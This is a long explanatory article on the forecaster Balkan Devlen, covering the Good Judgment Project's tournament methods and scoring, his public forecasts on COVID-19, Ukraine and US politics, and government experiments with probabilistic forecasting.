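# Balkan Devlen on superforecasting: his Good Judgment experience, his methods and the case for accountable forecasting in government

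## The forecasting tournament of 2011–2015 and its methods

Balkan Devlen is an international relations scholar and geopolitical forecaster in Ottawa. He is a senior fellow at two Canadian think tanks, the Macdonald-Laurier Institute and the Montreal Institute for Global Security, and an adjunct research professor at Carleton University. According to his current biography, *Balkan Devlen*, he qualified as a "Superforecaster" in the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won a forecasting competition run by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. The project's leaders, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, co-founded Good Judgment Inc. to sell forecasts and training, and Devlen is now a forecaster and trainer for the company. Longterm Wiki's *Our Team*, a copy of the company's staff page from March 2026, lists him as a senior consultant.

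"Superforecaster" originally meant a volunteer whose scores ranked in about the top 2% of the project. Good Judgment Inc. now holds the word as a trademark. Because the title is based on a scored record, its value depends on how the tournament worked.

### The contest

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes such contests as level-playing-field competitions. Everyone gives probabilities for the same kind of question, and the scores show which people, teams or algorithms were most accurate. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, sponsored the 2011–2015 tournament. It paid five university teams to find out how best to draw probabilities from large crowds and combine them.

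Intelligence analysts mostly expressed uncertainty in words, and readers take the same words to mean different things. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the Bay of Pigs as an example. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the invasion had roughly a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean better odds.

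In the lecture *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää (2023) reports that the Good Judgment Project collected over a million forecasts from over 20,000 forecasters on over 500 questions. IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second season, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, and the project continued until 2015.

A typical question was whether the European Union would grant Serbia candidate status by 31 December 2011. Forecasting opened on 1 September, and the question resolved as "no" because Serbia had not become a candidate by the deadline. Other questions concerned Silvio Berlusconi's hold on office, the extent of Arctic sea ice, and whether any country would announce it was leaving the eurozone. Each had a deadline and an outcome that an outsider could check. In the first two seasons, questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise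 their estimates as often as they liked.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes who took part in those seasons. The volunteers came through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests. Some 83% were men and 76% were US citizens. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions in the first season received $150 regardless of accuracy, so the rewards for accuracy were a place on the leader board and, for a few, promotion. At the end of that season the project took the five best forecasters from each of its twelve experimental conditions and put these sixty people, the first superforecasters, into five teams of twelve. It repeated the selection every year.

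### The method on one question

The project taught a method that is easiest to follow through an example. In this invented example, forecasters are asked whether the government of Norland, a fictional country, will lose a confidence vote in parliament between 1 January and 30 June.

Forecasting questions need careful wording. "Will the government of Norland collapse?" would leave people arguing afterwards over whether a reshuffle or an early election counted. It is clearer to ask whether the government will lose a confidence vote between two given dates, because the vote leaves an official record and the dates define the period that counts.

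Next the forecaster looks for comparable past cases. Suppose that coalition governments with narrow majorities in neighbouring countries lost a confidence vote in six of sixty half-year periods. The base rate is then 10%. Other classes of cases would give different figures, perhaps 3% for all parliamentary governments and 20% for Norland's own turbulent last decade. There is no rule for choosing the right class, so the project's training told people to consider several.

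The forecaster considers what is particular about Norland only after this step. The majority is thinner than in most of the sixty cases, which is a reason to raise the estimate. But an election is due in the autumn anyway, so the opposition has less reason to force one early. The forecaster decides that the two roughly cancel out and stays at 10%.

In February the junior coalition partner pulls its ministers out of the cabinet. The useful thing to ask is how much likelier this walkout would be if the government were going to lose a vote than if it were going to survive. Say three times: 30% of doomed governments go through such a walkout and 10% of the survivors do. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by three gives 3 to 9, or 25%. The same sum in probabilities is

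0.10 × 0.30 / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.03 / 0.12 = 0.25.

Raising the forecast from 10% to 60% would be justified only if the walkout were more than thirteen times as likely before a defeat as it is otherwise. After a dramatic headline, people are tempted to jump to 60% or 70% without evidence that strong.

The forecaster then shares the number and the reasons with the team. A teammate points out that the same party has walked out twice before and come back within a week both times. If a walkout is only one and a half times as likely before a defeat as otherwise, the answer is 14%. The formula can't show which ratio is right, but the disagreement is now only about that ratio. A lack of news should also change the forecast. If nothing had happened by the end of March, half the period would have passed and the original 10% should have fallen to about 5%.

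A real question from the first season followed much of this course. It was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report that the best forecasters began near 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the trained teams ended up with worse scores on this question than untrained people working alone, though a single question is weak evidence for or against a method.

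The project asked trained forecasters to tag their explanations with the lessons they had used. According to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, comparison classes were the only lesson associated with significantly better forecasts. This correlation is based on self-reports, so it supports starting from base rates but doesn't prove that doing so improved the forecasts.

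### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they put at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. A good forecaster also needs resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to those that do not. If a fifth of the events on a list happen, someone who answers 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because their forecasts do not distinguish the likely events from the unlikely ones.

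The tournament used the Brier score, which is sensitive to both. For a question with two outcomes, it adds up the squared error on each, so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong). A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it does not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 or 1.62. Raising a forecast from 70% to 90% therefore improves the score by 0.16 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.64 if it does not.

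Suppose the true chance is 70%. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. Saying 90% gives 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50, which is exactly what a shrug of 50% would earn. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(*q* − *p*)².

The first term is the uncertainty in the world, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for reporting a probability other than the true one, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". Forecasters can expect their best average score by reporting what they believe.

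The volunteers did fairly well by this standard, except when they declared an outcome certain. Those forecasts were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues attributed this to a lack of updating.

### How much each ingredient helped

The project built experiments into its own entry. In the first season it assigned people at random to no training, training in scenarios or training in probability, and also to different ways of working: alone, alone but with sight of the crowd's forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market. The second season kept the more successful arrangements and added the superforecaster teams. These are the second season's average Brier scores, from Mellers and colleagues, for questions open at least a month:

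| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The training module took about 45 minutes and covered base rates, averaging several estimates, and common errors such as overconfidence. In the middle weeks it improved individuals' scores by about 8%. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found similar gains of 6 to 11% over the control group across all four years. The effect is modest, but random assignment makes it credible, and it lasted for months after a single session. Training helped less consistently within teams, and trained teams did no better than untrained ones in the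 first or last week.

Teams made a larger difference, scoring 18% better than individuals among untrained forecasters and 22% better among trained ones in the middle weeks. The result was uncertain beforehand because people who work separately make separate mistakes, which tend to cancel in an average, while groups can talk themselves into a shared one. The project had warned its teams about this and taught them to criticise each other's reasoning constructively. In the first season, people who could see the crowd's numbers but not discuss them scored between the individuals and the teams, so part of the benefit seems to come from exchanging reasons.

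The largest gap in the table is between the superforecasters and everyone else. In the middle weeks, they did about a third better than trained teams. If the first season's winners had only been lucky, their results would have fallen back towards the average, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that this did not happen two years in a row. Kokotajlo reports some slippage, with roughly 70% keeping their place in the top 2% from one year to the next. On either account, skill was involved. The gap is still the hardest in the table to interpret, because the project had no comparison group of top scorers working alone, so the design cannot separate the skill people brought with them from what the project gave them.

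The scores also partly reflect effort. Superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for forecasters on ordinary teams. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 participants over two years and found that the better forecasters spent more time deliberating and updated more often. Because the score is an average over every day a question is open, someone who checks the news daily has an advantage over an equally shrewd person who answers only once.

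The last ingredient was aggregation, or combining many forecasts into one. The project's best formula took the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds, gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then usually pushed the result towards 0 or 1. If five people each arrive at 70% from partly different evidence, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them has. Squaring the odds of 7 to 3, for instance, turns 70% into about 84%. If all five had read the same article, the push would be a mistake, so the project used past data to estimate how far to push.

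Mellers and colleagues report in their 2019 chapter that this method beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%. Kokotajlo quotes the project's figures of 60% for the first season and 78% for the second. The formula should not get all the credit for those margins, because the project had also selected and trained the forecasters and put them in teams.

### Why it worked: bias, information and noise

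The project's designers intended the training to correct biases, the teams to pool information, and the elite teams to bring together the people best at interpreting the news. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) re-examined the data to see whether the methods had worked this way. Tetlock and Mellers were among the co-authors, so the revised account came from within the project.

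A coin example illustrates their three terms simply. Someone has to forecast whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads, and the base rate is 25%.

- A forecaster who learns the first toss will say either 0% or 50%. Those answers vary with the truth, and that is information.
- A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, too high on average. That is bias.
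- A forecaster who hears about some unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first will also say 0% or 50%, but at random. That is noise.

Nobody can tell these apart from a single forecast, but a statistical model can separate them over about a hundred questions. The researchers compared the groups' forecasts from thirty days before each question resolved.

Reducing noise accounted for the largest part of the improvement in every comparison. Training cut individuals' Brier scores by 6.2% through less noise, 0.8% through less bias and not at all through better information. Teamwork among trained people cut scores by 8.1% through less noise, 6.0% through less bias and 3.8% through better information. Superforecasters' scores were lower than those of trained teams by 16.9%, 10.0% and 6.4%, respectively. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters' accuracy comes more from discipline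 than from unusually incisive readings of the news.

That conclusion needs qualifying, because the model counts overconfidence as noise rather than bias. Training that reduced overconfidence would therefore appear as noise reduction, though most psychologists would call it debiasing. Superforecasters' low noise is also partly a result of selection, since an erratic forecaster was unlikely to qualify. The pattern may not hold for other kinds of forecaster. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies the same breakdown to a language model trained under several scoring rules. The version trained on the Brier score improved little through noise reduction and gained more from information than any other version.

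The analysis also found that superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams in roughly the last ten days before a question resolved, because they pushed the probabilities of unlikely events too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the competition itself was the cause. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% does slightly worse on average, by about 0.004 on the 0-to-2 Brier scale, but gets a better score nineteen times in twenty. Honest forecasts give the best expected Brier score, but some superforecasters may have cared more about coming first.

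## Devlen on forecasting in practice, 2020–2021

On 27 March 2020 the Macdonald-Laurier Institute released a podcast in which Devlen discussed COVID-19 with David Manheim, a researcher in health and risk communication at the University of Haifa. Both were superforecasters who were then forecasting the spread and impact of the virus for Good Judgment. According to the institute's description, they talked about existential risks, philosophy and pandemics, what governments were doing, how long the pandemic might last, and their advice for policymakers.

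### Forecasting a pandemic

An existential risk is a threat that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Forecasts of such risks are hard to score because the worst events are rare and nobody would be left to score forecasts after an extinction. Rarity is a problem even for severe pandemics. Suppose one strikes once in fifty years, and one forecaster puts the chance at 2% every year while another puts it at 0%. After fifty years, their average Brier scores would be 0.0392 and 0.0400, so the forecaster who never gave any warning would do only slightly worse.

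The economist Tyler Cowen raised a related objection in Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox*, suggesting to Tetlock that the world might have been better off with a few more extreme voices who were usually wrong but kept insisting on the danger of a pandemic. Tetlock replied that mainstream epidemiologists had already been giving such warnings for about twenty years. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) also notes that many reports and war games had described just such a pandemic. On this account, governments had enough warnings but did too little about them, and a better-calibrated forecast would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

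Axios contrasts strategic foresight with forecasting. In strategic foresight, people imagine several possible futures, which can give them a kind of substitute experience of events with no clear precedent. Forecasters split the future into separate events and give each a probability. Devlen works with both, and in October 2020 he published a post in his newsletter, "Probabilistic Foresight", which according to its subtitle offers a way to combine them and keep 80% of the benefits.

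Good Judgment's forecasters, meanwhile, were answering narrower questions. Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022), the company's own review of its record, covers nine questions about the return to normal life. These are four of them:

| Question | Opened | Outcome | Brier score | Steady forecast with the same score | Days with the right answer above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will American football or baseball next hold a regular-season game? | 24 April 2020 | 23 July 2020 | 0.007 | 94% | 100% |
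| When will Disney World's Magic Kingdom reopen? | 24 April 2020 | 11 July 2020 | 0.043 | 85% | 83% |
| When will the German Bundesliga next admit the public to a match? | 15 May 2020 | 19 September 2020 | 0.298 | 61% | 46% |
| Will the Tokyo Olympics take place as scheduled in 2021? | 31 July 2020 | Opened 23 July 2021 | 0.086 | 79% | 93% |

The percentages in the fifth column are rough conversions of the scores, not the company's figures. Each is the probability a forecaster would have had to give every day, on a question with two possible answers, to earn the same score.

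The baseball forecast looks the most impressive. In April Anthony Fauci, the leading US infectious disease expert, had implied that there might be no season. The forecasters gave more weight to the money at stake and to the return of sport in South Korea and elsewhere. They were also a little fortunate, because the correct answer was a return in June or July, and a nine-day delay would have made it wrong.

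The forecasters did less well on the Bundesliga question. From early July they gave a high probability to the answer that turned out to be right. Then in mid-August Chancellor Angela Merkel ruled out the return of fans, and Germany's health ministers agreed to keep the ban until at least the end of October. The forecasters lowered their probability, but in September the teams let in limited crowds anyway. The change in their forecast still seems reasonable, because a head of government's statement about her own country's rules is normally strong evidence, and a forecaster who ignored such statements would do worse over time.

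According to the review, the group forecast eight of the nine questions accurately, meaning with a Brier score below 0.2. But the company chose these nine from more than forty pandemic questions that closed between March 2020 and August 2021. None of the nine was about infections or deaths, the subjects closest to Devlen and Manheim's work in March. The review also reports the Olympics score inconsistently, as 0.086 in one place and 0.109 in another.

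Its comparisons are with headlines and officials' remarks, which nobody can score in the same way. So it can't show whether superforecasters reliably outperform subject experts in the experts' own fields, the larger claim made in the Future of Life Institute's April 2020 podcast *On Superforecasting with Robert de Neufville*.

These results come from combined forecasts, and individual members can differ widely from the group, so the results don't measure Devlen's own accuracy either. Global Guessing, a website about geopolitical forecasting, later interviewed Manheim about a COVID-19 question on which he had beaten a crowd of superforecasters.

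### From the tournament to the classroom

Devlen was the first guest on Global Guessing's weekly podcast, in February 2021. The 49-minute episode, "Theory in Forecasting, Incentives, Prediction Retrospectives", covers how he came to numerical forecasting and became a superforecaster, how forecasters can use social science theories in their predictions, why forecasting has little presence in universities, and how some of his past predictions turned out.

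Devlen came to forecasting as a scholar of how leaders make foreign policy decisions, and he went on to teach it as well as practise it. The University of Copenhagen's *Forecasting in International Relations* describes a course he coordinated for up to 25 students. The course included two practical workshops, and students had to forecast real events throughout the semester on Good Judgment Open, the company's public forecasting site. They received detailed feedback on their performance at the end.

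The reading list balanced Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* with an essay by Nassim Nicholas Taleb on the limits of statistics. It also included articles on statistical models of political instability and on game theory and role-playing as ways to predict decisions in conflicts. According to its description, the course would also cover the pitfalls of forecasting in international relations.

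The students' grades depended partly on the quality of their participation but not on their accuracy. Few questions close within a semester, so luck would have a large effect on a ranking by accuracy. Grades based on rank would also tempt students to exaggerate, as some superforecasters seem to have done in the tournament.

### Using theory in a forecast

In June 2022, Devlen gave a fairly full account of how he connects social science theories, which are general claims about causes, to forecasts of whether a particular event will happen by a particular date. He was asked on the Canadian news podcast The Big Story how the war in Ukraine might end.

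He said he looks first at material facts: weapons, ammunition, trucks and soldiers, and how quickly each side can replace them. He then considers the main decision-makers, trying to work out, for example, what information reaches Vladimir Putin and how Putin ranks victory, defeat, compromise and stalemate. In Devlen's view, what matters is how leaders see their own interests, regardless of the interests outsiders attribute to them. Finally, he considers the international context, including food and energy prices and the unity of Ukraine's Western supporters.

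The part about decision-makers rests on the theory that leaders choose means that suit their ends, given what they believe. Devlen therefore rejected the interviewer's suggestion that Putin was irrational. The attempt to seize Kyiv made sense to someone who believed that Ukrainians would welcome Russian troops, and when it failed, Putin changed tactics and concentrated on the Donbas, in the east. This matters for a forecast because a leader who adapts after a failure may fight on for a long time.

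But after a leader acts, it is nearly always possible to find some belief that makes the action look sensible, so the theory helps with prediction only if the forecaster commits to a view of the leader's beliefs beforehand.

Devlen also drew on past cases, saying that wars of this type tend either to end very quickly with one side's victory or to last a long time. Since Russia had not won in the first days, he expected a long war and no negotiated settlement in the next 18 months. That period ended in December 2023 without a settlement. He was vaguer about the front, saying that the next few months would determine the long-term battle lines. Ukraine retook much of the Kharkiv region that September and the city of Kherson in November. Whether this contradicts him depends on how many months he meant, which a specific date would have made clear.

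Theory can also guide the choice of past cases. In August 2020, mass protests followed a disputed presidential election in Belarus. That month, in *Hindsight 20/20*, the newsletter he had started that summer, Devlen wrote about four possible fates for President Alexander Lukashenko: "Lukashescu, Lukanovych, Lukassad, or Lukaduro?" The puns evidently refer to Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania, who was overthrown in a revolution; Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine, who fled; Bashar al-Assad of Syria, who fought a civil war to stay; and Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, who had outlasted the protests against him. All four had faced mass protests, so a forecaster needs some idea of why rulers fall to decide which of them Lukashenko most resembled.

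An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Protesters fill a country's capital, and the question is whether its president will leave office within six months. Of the forty presidents who have faced protests of this size, twelve left within six months.

One theory is that presidents give up when the crowds are large enough, which makes all forty cases comparable and the base rate 30%. A rival theory is that presidents give up only when they stop believing that the security forces will obey them. The comparable cases are then the twenty in which the president had put loyal associates in command, as this president has. Only two of those twenty presidents left, so the base rate is 10%.

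Now the commander of the interior troops resigns in public. If only the crowds matter, this is weak evidence and the forecast stays at 30%. If obedience matters, the resignation might be six times as likely when the president is about to leave as when he is not. Odds of 1 to 9 become 6 to 9, so the rival theory's forecast rises from 10% to 40% and is now the higher of the two. The forecaster uses each theory to decide which cases to count and how much weight to give the news, but neither theory produces a forecast by itself.

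Tetlock's earlier research is a reason to be careful with this. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he followed 284 experts for about twenty years and collected more than 80,000 predictions. Lynn Thoman, the host of 3 Takeaways, says that the experts did about as well as "dart-tossing chimpanzees" and that the most confident did much worse than their humbler colleagues. Tetlock also found that "foxes", who use many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big theory. He borrowed both terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.

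This doesn't conflict with using theory the way the example does. The hedgehogs went wrong by relying on a single theory and defending it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Tetlock illustrated the habit with arguments about Ronald Reagan and the Cold War. One side was sure that the Soviet Union would have pushed further if it had seen weakness. Liberals thought that it was collapsing anyway and that Reagan had wasted hundreds of billions of dollars. People can hold such positions indefinitely, because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. Forecasts that give a probability and a date make this harder, because they can be scored. If the forecaster in the example relied on the crowd theory for twenty presidents and scored badly, that would be a reason to trust the theory less.

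Someone who has spent a career studying how leaders decide will probably look there first to explain events, even where the price of bread matters more. Tetlock's study can't show that a hedgehog would improve by giving up the big theory, because he observed how experts already thought rather than assigning them a style. People who like certainty may be drawn to grand theories. Theory may be most useful in choosing comparison classes, the one lesson linked to better forecasts in the later tournament.

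### Forecasting in universities

The Global Guessing interview also covered why forecasting has little presence in academia. This is true in the narrower sense that universities rarely ask scholars to state probabilities for particular events and then score their accuracy. Political scientists have long built statistical models to predict instability and civil conflict, and several of their articles were on Devlen's Copenhagen reading list.

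Incentives probably explain much of this. Academics build careers by explaining things, and a new explanation of an old war can make someone's reputation even if it doesn't help anyone predict the next one. Journals are also slow, so a question that closes in three months will usually be resolved before reviewers have read the paper. And a poor forecasting score is more embarrassing than a disputed interpretation, especially for a senior professor who might score worse than a student.

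Audiences outside universities do little to correct this. Tetlock said on Conversations with Tyler that accuracy is often not the first thing people want from forecasters, who also provide ideological reassurance and entertainment.

There are exceptions, some of them recent. Chadefaux, a political scientist at Trinity College Dublin, lists a postgraduate seminar on social forecasting and an undergraduate one on forecasting conflict. Jagiellonian University's *Forecasting in the Complex, Turbulent World*, a two-week summer course in Kraków in 2024, included identifying a forecaster's theoretical assumptions, a subject close to the one Devlen discussed in 2021. Clay Graubard, a co-founder of Global Guessing, later told 80,000 Hours that he was writing his master's thesis at Oxford on geopolitical forecasting and the use of international relations theory.

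Good Judgment ran a free forecasting challenge with prizes for university students from August to December 2025. Forecasting still has only a small presence in education. Most of these examples are optional courses or depend on one interested teacher, and the student challenge was run by a company that sells forecasting.

### Devlen's own forecasts

Some of Devlen's own forecasts are public, mostly in *Hindsight 20/20*. In August 2020 he wrote about Lukashenko and a coming "politico-legal crisis" in the United States, and he published updates on his forecasts in September and October. By the time of the Global Guessing interview, both outcomes were clearer. Donald Trump had contested his election defeat in the courts, and a crowd of his supporters had attacked the Capitol. Lukashenko was still in power, and Good Judgment Open's *Before 11 November 2020, will Alexander Lukashenko cease to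 be the president* (2020) had closed with the answer "No".

A "politico-legal crisis" is too loosely defined to score. Devlen's forecasts before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine are more useful because he gave numbers. On 6 February 2022 he put the chance of military action at 70% and of "a proper ground invasion" at 50/50. On 12 February he raised his forecast to 75%. According to the summary on Reletter's directory page for the newsletter *Hindsight 20/20*, this covered military action involving ground troops before 1 April, including an official Russian move into the parts of Donbas that Russia already controlled in practice. On 18 February he wrote that Donbas looked increasingly likely to be where things would start, and asked whether they would end there. Russia attacked across much of the country on 24 February.

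On the tournament's scale, if the event happens, a 75% forecast has a Brier score of 0.125, a 70% forecast 0.18 and a 50% forecast 0.50. Some of the increase from 50% to 75% may come from the later forecast's broader definition rather than an update on the same question. The later forecast counted an official deployment into occupied Donbas, which would hardly have been "a proper ground invasion".

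The outcome was far from obvious at the time, and Devlen came closer to predicting it than two experts quoted in the Washington Examiner's *As Putin keeps the world guessing, experts bet he won’t invade Ukraine*. John Herbst, a former US ambassador to Ukraine, thought Putin was bluffing, and James Stavridis, a former NATO commander, expected him to take at most a piece of the south-east.

Devlen was not alone, however. *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine* reports that shortly before the war, the community median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 79%, while the site's own method of combining forecasts gave 65%. The Metaculus question asked whether Russia would invade new territory at any time in 2022. Its deadline was later than Devlen's but its definition was stricter, so the numbers don't show who did better. Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* also warns about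 comparing Ukraine forecasts with different end dates.

The day after the invasion, Devlen joined the hosts of the NonProphets podcast to go over their forecasts of the war while their reasoning was still fresh.

A few forecasts can't establish anyone's calibration. If a perfectly calibrated person gave twenty separate events a 75% chance, about fifteen should happen, but chance alone could easily produce anything from eleven to nineteen. Devlen has made far fewer than twenty public forecasts with numerical probabilities, and those about Ukraine in February 2022 all depended on the same decision in Moscow.

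His scores would answer the question better, but they do not appear to be public. His biographies mention that he qualified as a superforecaster but give no scores. Some public forecasting sites do publish members' accuracy. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, for example, shows members' accuracy ranks on their profile pages.

Devlen's qualification as a superforecaster is still some evidence of his skill. Kokotajlo notes that on one set of questions from the tournament's second year, random guessing would have scored 0.53, while the best superforecaster scored 0.14. Devlen was probably much better than a typical volunteer when he qualified, and since most superforecasters kept their rank from year to year, he probably still is. The title doesn't show where he ranks among superforecasters, or whether he is better on his specialities, Russia and NATO, than on other questions.

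## Calibrated forecasting in government, 2021–2026

### Devlen's case for probabilities

In January 2022, a year after the attack on the US Capitol, some commentators were predicting an American civil war. Devlen disagreed in Canada's National Post. His article, *The US Will Not Descend into Civil War or Dictatorship* (2022), contains his clearest argument for numerical forecasts.

Devlen complained that the warnings left unclear what would count as a civil war, which could mean anything from clashes between rival groups to fighting between forces loyal to rival authorities. He also objected that they came without probabilities. Strategy, he argued, is about choosing priorities and matching limited resources to them, and nobody can decide how much to spend on a danger without some idea of how likely it is.

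In a hypothetical case, Ottawa can spend $10 million on preparations that would save $250 million if a political crisis closed the US border. The preparations are worth the money if the chance of a closure is above 4%. An adviser who calls a closure "possible" could mean 1%, which wouldn't justify the spending, or 10%, which would. If the adviser's range were 30% to 60%, the government should prepare, and a more exact number would not change the decision.

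Devlen himself put the chance of a civil war in the United States at "no more than a couple percent" over the next three years. The country had had one civil war in 246 years, or about 1.2% for a three-year period, and almost no country with such an advanced economy had ever had one. He thought polarisation was unlikely to outweigh those precedents. A single war is a weak basis for a rate, though, and the true figure could be several times higher.

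No civil war broke out in the three years, but that is very weak evidence about whether such a low forecast was right, as with forecasts of rare pandemics. Devlen fell a little short of his own standard. He wrote of civil war "as commonly defined" without giving a definition, and he put no numbers on the developments he thought more likely, such as more violence against politicians and judges and a more transactional foreign policy. Later events, including the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 and the tariffs on Canada in 2025, broadly fit both predictions, but nobody can score them because he gave no threshold or date.

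His earlier advice to Ottawa relied even more on words. In September 2020, Devlen (2020) urged the government to prepare for a crisis after that year's US election. He called low-level violence "very likely" and a military intervention an event of "exceedingly low probability". He wanted officials to run wargames, talk discreetly to allies and avoid taking sides. In the matrix games he recommended, players propose actions and argue about whether those actions would succeed, and an umpire or a roll of the dice settles the result. Devlen valued such games for exposing vulnerabilities and testing how well a policy holds up in different circumstances. The games can do this without anyone assigning a probability to the scenario.

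Neither article asks the government to record and score its analysts' forecasts. Devlen's connection with scoring and training comes through his work. According to the NATO Association of Canada's *Dr. Balkan Devlen*, he has advised and trained defence and intelligence agencies in NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. His clients have also included large financial institutions and UN agencies. According to his biography, *Balkan Devlen*, he co-founded Pendulum Geopolitical Advisory, an Ottawa consultancy. He could therefore gain if governments bought more forecasting, which is a reason to look closely at what has happened when they tried it.

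### Government programmes

For about ten years, until 2020, US intelligence analysts could trade on world events in a prediction market on a classified network. In such a market, a contract might be worth 100 points if an event happens. A price of 30 points then implies a chance of about 30%. Traders who think the chance is higher will buy, which raises the price.

The market seems to have been fairly accurate. In 2018, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared its forecasts with ordinary intelligence reports on the same questions, asking readers to estimate the probabilities the reports implied. The market's forecasts were considerably more accurate. Its weakness was probably its place in the organisation. Analysts took part voluntarily and earned little professional credit for it, while their managers and readers kept asking for written reports.

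Two years after the market closed, Perry World House's *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022) recommended a new US government platform that would ask people for explicit percentages and aggregate them, with no trading. This has practical advantages when few people take part, because a market with little trading may keep a stale price for weeks. A price also doesn't show who believes what or why. If each analyst gives a percentage, organisers can give more weight to those with good records and ask dissenters for their reasons.

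Individual agencies have also experimented with forecasting. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, published a case study of the State Department's bureau for international narcotics and law enforcement, which used Good Judgment's tournaments. CNAS argued that forecasts help an organisation adapt only if they are precise, probabilistic and continuously updated.

Britain opened an internal forecasting site, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, the government wanted to improve intelligence analysis, especially long-range forecasts of events that immediate crises tend to push aside. In its early period, the site collected more than 10,000 forecasts from 1,300 forecasters in 41 parts of government.

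Those totals work out at about eight forecasts per person, roughly as many as a superforecaster in the original tournament made on a single question. The Economist reported in 2021 that about 200 people used the site regularly. The rest may have tried it once or twice, which would be normal for a voluntary website but leaves too few forecasts to judge most individuals' accuracy. The government does not appear to have published the site's accuracy scores.

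Britain's written intelligence assessments use a yardstick that ties words to ranges of probability, so "likely" means 55% to 75%. This solves much of the problem of readers interpreting words differently, but the ranges are still a rough basis for scoring. If a "likely" event happens, the Brier score is 0.405 for a forecast of 55% and 0.125 for a forecast of 75%.

Canada has invested more visibly in strategic foresight. *Canada's emerging foresight landscape* (2020) describes Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight organisation, and newer efforts at Global Affairs Canada, the Standards Council of Canada and the Canadian Forest Service. At least one of these units has lasted. The Balsillie School's *2026 Global Trends Report* (2026) acknowledges support from the Foreign Policy Research and Foresight Division at Global Affairs Canada.

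But Canada also produced one of the best studies of scored forecasting inside any government. David Mandel, a government defence scientist, and Alan Barnes, a former intelligence manager, published it in 2014. They checked 1,514 forecasts from a strategic intelligence unit's reports against what happened. The analysts were well calibrated and good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Their main error was underconfidence. They tended to give less extreme probabilities than their knowledge justified, especially on harder questions and those most important for policy.

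Underconfidence is fairly easy to correct once someone has compared forecasts with outcomes. If events that analysts put at 75% happen 90% of the time, a manager can adjust the next 75% forecast upwards. This is possible only if analysts give numerical probabilities instead of just calling events "likely". Mandel and Barnes found that such adjustments removed much of the error.

### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

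Advocates of superforecasting often say that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by about 30%, even though the analysts could read classified material. David Ignatius popularized the figure in a November 2013 Washington Post column. The closest published evidence is a later study in which Seth Goldstein and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with those of the intelligence community's prediction market. On the same questions, the project's best combined forecast had a Brier score about a third lower than the market's.

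This compared two systems with different forecasters and different ways of combining their forecasts. The project used its aggregation formula, while the analysts' forecast was the price in a market with little trading. The project's own prediction markets did only about as well as the analysts' market. Much of the 30% difference therefore probably came from the method of aggregation, and the result doesn't show whether a typical superforecaster would beat a typical analyst.

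The Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters* reviewed the wider evidence and found less reason to be confident in the forecasters' advantage. The best forecasters seemed slightly better than subject experts, but it found only a handful of studies, and these did not show a huge advantage for forecasters as a class.

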